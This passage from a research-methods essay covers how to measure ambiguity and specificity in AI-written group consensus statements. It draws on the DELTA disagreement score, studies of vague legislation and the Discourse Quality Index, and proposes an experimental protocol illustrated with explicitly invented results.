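5. The average over all cases is the statement's ambiguity score.

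Suppose ten people apply the two invented speed-limit statements to the case above. All ten say the call for 20 mph near schools prohibits the case, so disagreement is 0. For the statement about safety and fairness, the five who want lower limits say it prohibits the case, and the five who like the current limits say it permits the case. Disagreement is 1, although all ten may have endorsed the statement.

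Disagreement is also 1 if all ten people say the statement neither permits nor prohibits the case. The researchers can separate individual uncertainty from disagreement between people, and they need different remedies for each. In an earlier study that the paper describes, Chen and Zhang (2023) reduced individual uncertainty by adding context, and reduced disagreement between people by having them deliberate.

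DELTA can miss a vague statement if everyone interprets it the same way. For example, if all ten people agree that the statement about safety and fairness permits speed limits of 20, 30 and 40 mph, its ambiguity score is 0, even though it rules out none of them. Researchers should therefore also report the share of cases that most people on both sides say the statement prohibits. This measure is close to the definition of specificity as what a statement rules out.

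The test is affordable with people. In the DELTA study, US adults applied 20 campus speech policies to 20 cases based on real controversies. Thirty people judged each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Independents and Democrats. Each participant was paid $6 to judge two policies, which took a median of 18 minutes. At that rate, 30 judgements of one policy cost $90 in participant payments.

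For consensus statements, the researchers used only simulated raters and didn't check their scores against human ones. GPT-5 wrote the cases and the descriptions of the raters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as each rater. On the campus policies, the simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, which the researchers call moderate.

The finding that ambiguity made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents rests on simulated scores for about 70 Habermas Machine statements on each of eight topics. The analysis also didn't account for the statements' length, and it can't show that ambiguity caused the difference in enthusiasm.

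The result also depends on the choice of cases, because any statement looks clear when tested on easy cases and ambiguous when tested on bizarre ones. Scores from studies that use different cases therefore aren't comparable.

Designers could also revise a statement to do better on this test. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much a panel of interpreters disagreed about whether AI systems had complied with written rules, then revised the rules to reduce the disagreement. Judgements became significantly more consistent across 5,000 scenarios. The same procedure could make a vague consensus statement clearer, but it could also give it a meaning that half the group rejects. The members would therefore have to rate the revised text, and the final test would need cases that weren't used in the revision.

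### What happens when the statement becomes more definite?

Researchers can also show raters a statement next to a more specific rival and ask which one the council should adopt. They should ask separately whether raters could accept each statement, because someone who prefers the vague one may still be willing to accept the other.

Some studies have come close to this test. On Habermolt, language models compared a statement from a "be specific" prompt with other statements, but people did not. In the abortion study, fresh participants rated a looser slate slightly higher than a more specific one, but the slates also took different positions. A cleaner experiment would keep the position the same and add one detail at a time. For example, the statement could first propose a lower speed limit near schools, then specify 20 mph, then a distance of 400 metres, then a deadline of next September.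 If support fell only when the distance was added, the group would know it still had to discuss the distance.

Whoever writes the more specific rival statement strongly influences the result. A badly chosen detail in the rival makes the vague statement look better than it is, and a popular but irrelevant detail makes it look worse. Raters may also prefer detail because it sounds competent.

The effect of detail can also depend on who proposes it. In *Policy Specificity and Effective Lawmaking*, Lauterbach, Volden and Wiseman studied bills in the US House of Representatives. Detailed bills helped representatives in influential positions, such as committee chairs, at the stages where they had particular influence. Other representatives did better with more general proposals. An experiment with consensus statements should therefore hide who or what wrote each text.

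Researchers can also rewrite the statement itself as a specific policy and measure support again. In the earlier example of school crossings, average support fell from 6 in both groups to 5.4 in group A and 4.4 in group B. The larger drop in group B shows that its support for the general statement was a less reliable guide to what the group would accept.

The same problem arises in politics. Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by about a percentage point, and its wording left real doubt about what a "yes" would have mandated. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* notes that Canada's parliament later passed the Clarity Act, which lets the House of Commons judge before the vote whether such a question is clear enough.

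Support can drop even when the statement was clear, because the policy may include a cost or a deadline that nobody had discussed, or people may have changed their minds since they rated the statement. One way to check whether the statement was vague is to ask two people with opposing views to turn it into a policy independently. They would have to write similar policies from the call for 20 mph near schools, but if they were given the statement about safety and fairness, one could write a 20 mph limit for the whole town and the other could leave every limit as it is.

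Waiting to see whether disputes arise would be less reliable. In *An (Un)clear Conscience Clause*, VanSickle-Ward and Hollis-Brusky (2013) studied US state laws that require health insurance to cover contraceptives. Most include exemptions for religious or moral objections, but the wording ranges from broad to precise. The more precise laws were the ones that led to court battles. They attribute this to who had the incentive and the means to mobilise. Precise wording mainly disadvantaged Catholic organisations, while broad wording mainly disadvantaged female employees. If nobody complains about a vague speed-limit statement, the people it harms may lack the means to organise.

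### Scoring specificity separately

Researchers can also measure specificity without asking anyone about support. VanSickle-Ward (2014), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, analysed the content of more than 250 health and welfare bills that 44 US states had passed. She found that on prominent issues, conflict between parties and interest groups led to more ambiguous laws, because vague wording let legislators compromise while still disagreeing over details.

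That is evidence that vagueness can win support among people who have to reach a deal. But the DELTA researchers found that in four public consultations on Polis, more ambiguous comments weren't reliably better at winning support from both main opinion groups. Citizens voting on comments have no bill to pass, so they may have less reason to accept a text that postpones a dispute.

VanSickle-Ward used separate coding schemes for mental health insurance, savings accounts and California legislation. *Agora* uses a shorter, more general version with a scale from 0 to 3. Ravi and colleagues applied it to students' policies, not to statements that a system had written for a group.

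Counting words would not expose a vague statement, although it would be easier. Lauterbach (2021), in *Signals from the Hill*, shows why with two imagined 1,000-word bills on sexual assault in the military. One sets up an advisory group and orders a study, while the other creates a reporting process, punishments and regular data collection. To capture such differences, she searched 13,770 bills for phrases that indicate more than 30 policy tools, such as fines, grants and deadlines. Her method relies on the standard phrases of US legislation, so it would probably miss an ordinary sentence about installing cameras.

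The Discourse Quality Index, another source for the *Agora* rubric, instead measures the quality of speeches in political debates. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) designed it in *Measuring Political Deliberation*. Coders look for demands, meaning proposals about what decision to make, and then code each speech in seven categories. These cover whether the speaker could participate freely, how well she justified her demands, whether she appealed to the common good, three kinds of respect, and whether she tried to find a compromise. Justification scores run from 0 for no reason to 3 for at least two complete ones.

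Two coders applied the index to 56 speeches from a debate in the British House of Commons and agreed on 91.5% of their judgements overall, but on 73% for the level of justification. The index can therefore be reliable, but it doesn't measure vagueness. A speech that appeals to everyone's safety could earn the code for the common good, while a demand for 20 mph limits that gives no reasons would get 0 for justification. Researchers can use the index to check whether a statement gives reasons, but they need a separate score for specificity.

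Human coders also need a procedure that keeps their judgements consistent. *Creation of a Longitudinal Legal Data Set to Support Legal Epidemiology Studies* describes one for state laws on mental health insurance, with a written protocol, blind coding of the laws in 10% of states, and meetings to reach consensus. Coders of consensus statements should also not know how much endorsement each statement received, because knowing might lead them to score popular statements higher.

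Detailed scoring may predict real disputes. According to the DELTA researchers, Hall and Paschal (2026) had a language model use a rubric to score the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out depending on future events. When one contract later led to a dispute and another didn't, the disputed one had been scored as less clear about 75% of the time. But the rubric was specific to those contracts, so a rubric for speed limits would need its own validation.

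The main danger of scoring specificity is rewarding needless detail. "The council should discuss road safety for 45 minutes on the second Tuesday in March and publish the minutes within ten days" contains several concrete details but doesn't commit the council to changing anything on the roads. A language model can easily add such details. To prevent this, coders could count only details that rule out something a group member proposed. They would then have to read the source opinions, but still not the ratings.

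### A combined protocol

Suppose researchers want to compare two versions of a system. Version X picks the draft with the highest predicted endorsement, and version Y also gives weight to specificity. The study could run as follows:

1. The researchers recruit 200 groups of five from the target population. Everyone writes an opinion about road safety in their area.
2. They randomly withhold one opinion in each group. Both versions use the other four opinions to write and select a statement.
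3. All five members rate both statements for agreement, in random order. They don't know which version wrote which statement, or whose opinion is missing.
4. Two fresh participants per group, 400 in total, rate the same two statements.
5. Three judges per group read the four source opinions one at a time. For each opinion, they decide whether the statement answers its main request by accepting it, rejecting it or recording a disagreement about it.
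6. Two coders score each statement's specificity from 0 to 3, without seeing the ratings or knowing which version wrote it.

These results are invented:

| Measure | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Included participants (800) | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Excluded participants (200) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Fresh participants (400) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Source opinions answered | 35% | 80% |
| Specificity (0 to 3) | 0.4 | 2.1 |

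Endorsement of X is higher among all three kinds of participant and differs less between them, so X would win if the researchers stopped after step 4. But the judges find that X leaves most members' requests unanswered, and the coders find that it commits to very little.

With a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between included and excluded participants has a margin of error of about 0.23 points, or somewhat less if members of the same group tend to rate similarly. X's gap of 0.1 is compatible with zero, but Y's gap of 0.4 is not. Y's gap is a concern mainly if the statement is meant to represent the whole town, and even then the average of 4.9 among fresh participants is above the neutral point of 4.

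X's vague statements could still be the most specific ones the groups could agree on. The researchers can check this because every member rated both versions. Suppose that in 110 of the 200 groups, all four included members at least somewhat agreed with Y's statement. If Y's statement was also more specific, those groups didn't need X's vague wording. Members of the other 90 groups might accept a different specific statement, so the researchers would have to test more of them before concluding that none would work.

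At the £14 per person that Bakker and colleagues spent, the 1,400 participants would cost about £20,000, before paying the judges and coders.

### Reading the pattern

The table below applies the same measures to other possible results. "Gap" means the difference between included and excluded participants.

| Gap | Fresh rating | Opinions answered | Specificity | Likely diagnosis | Still ambiguous? |
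|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Low | Few | High | Fit to the sample | Yes: a lasting preference of one or two members can look the same as a passing mood |
| Large | Low | Most | High | Tailoring to the group | Only if the target population is unclear |
| Small | High | Few | Low | Blandness | Yes: the group may agree on nothing more specific |
| Small | High | Most | High | Broad substantive agreement | Less so, but people may read key terms differently |
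| Small | High | Most | Low | None | Yes: a fair record of disagreement, or general wording that judges read generously |
| Small | Low | Few | High | None | Yes: the system may have ignored the opinions, or the judges may have missed how it used them |

"High" and "low" have no fixed meaning here. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research on deliberation has no thresholds for high and low quality either, so they use a best-practice case as a benchmark. Researchers could create a similar benchmark by asking experienced mediators to write statements from some of the same opinions, then putting those statements through the whole protocol.

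A small follow-up is enough to resolve some of the ambiguous patterns. For example, the researchers can ask members to rate the statement again a week later to separate a passing mood from a lasting preference. If the gap disappears, the statement probably matched their mood at the time.

Even a statement that fits the pattern for broad substantive agreement needs to be tested with concrete cases. "Introduce a 20 mph limit near schools" scores 2 for specificity because it includes a number. But parents may take "near" to mean every street on the way to school, while drivers may think only of the street outside the gate. Both groups could rate the statement at 6, and their disagreement would appear only when someone asked them about a street three blocks away.
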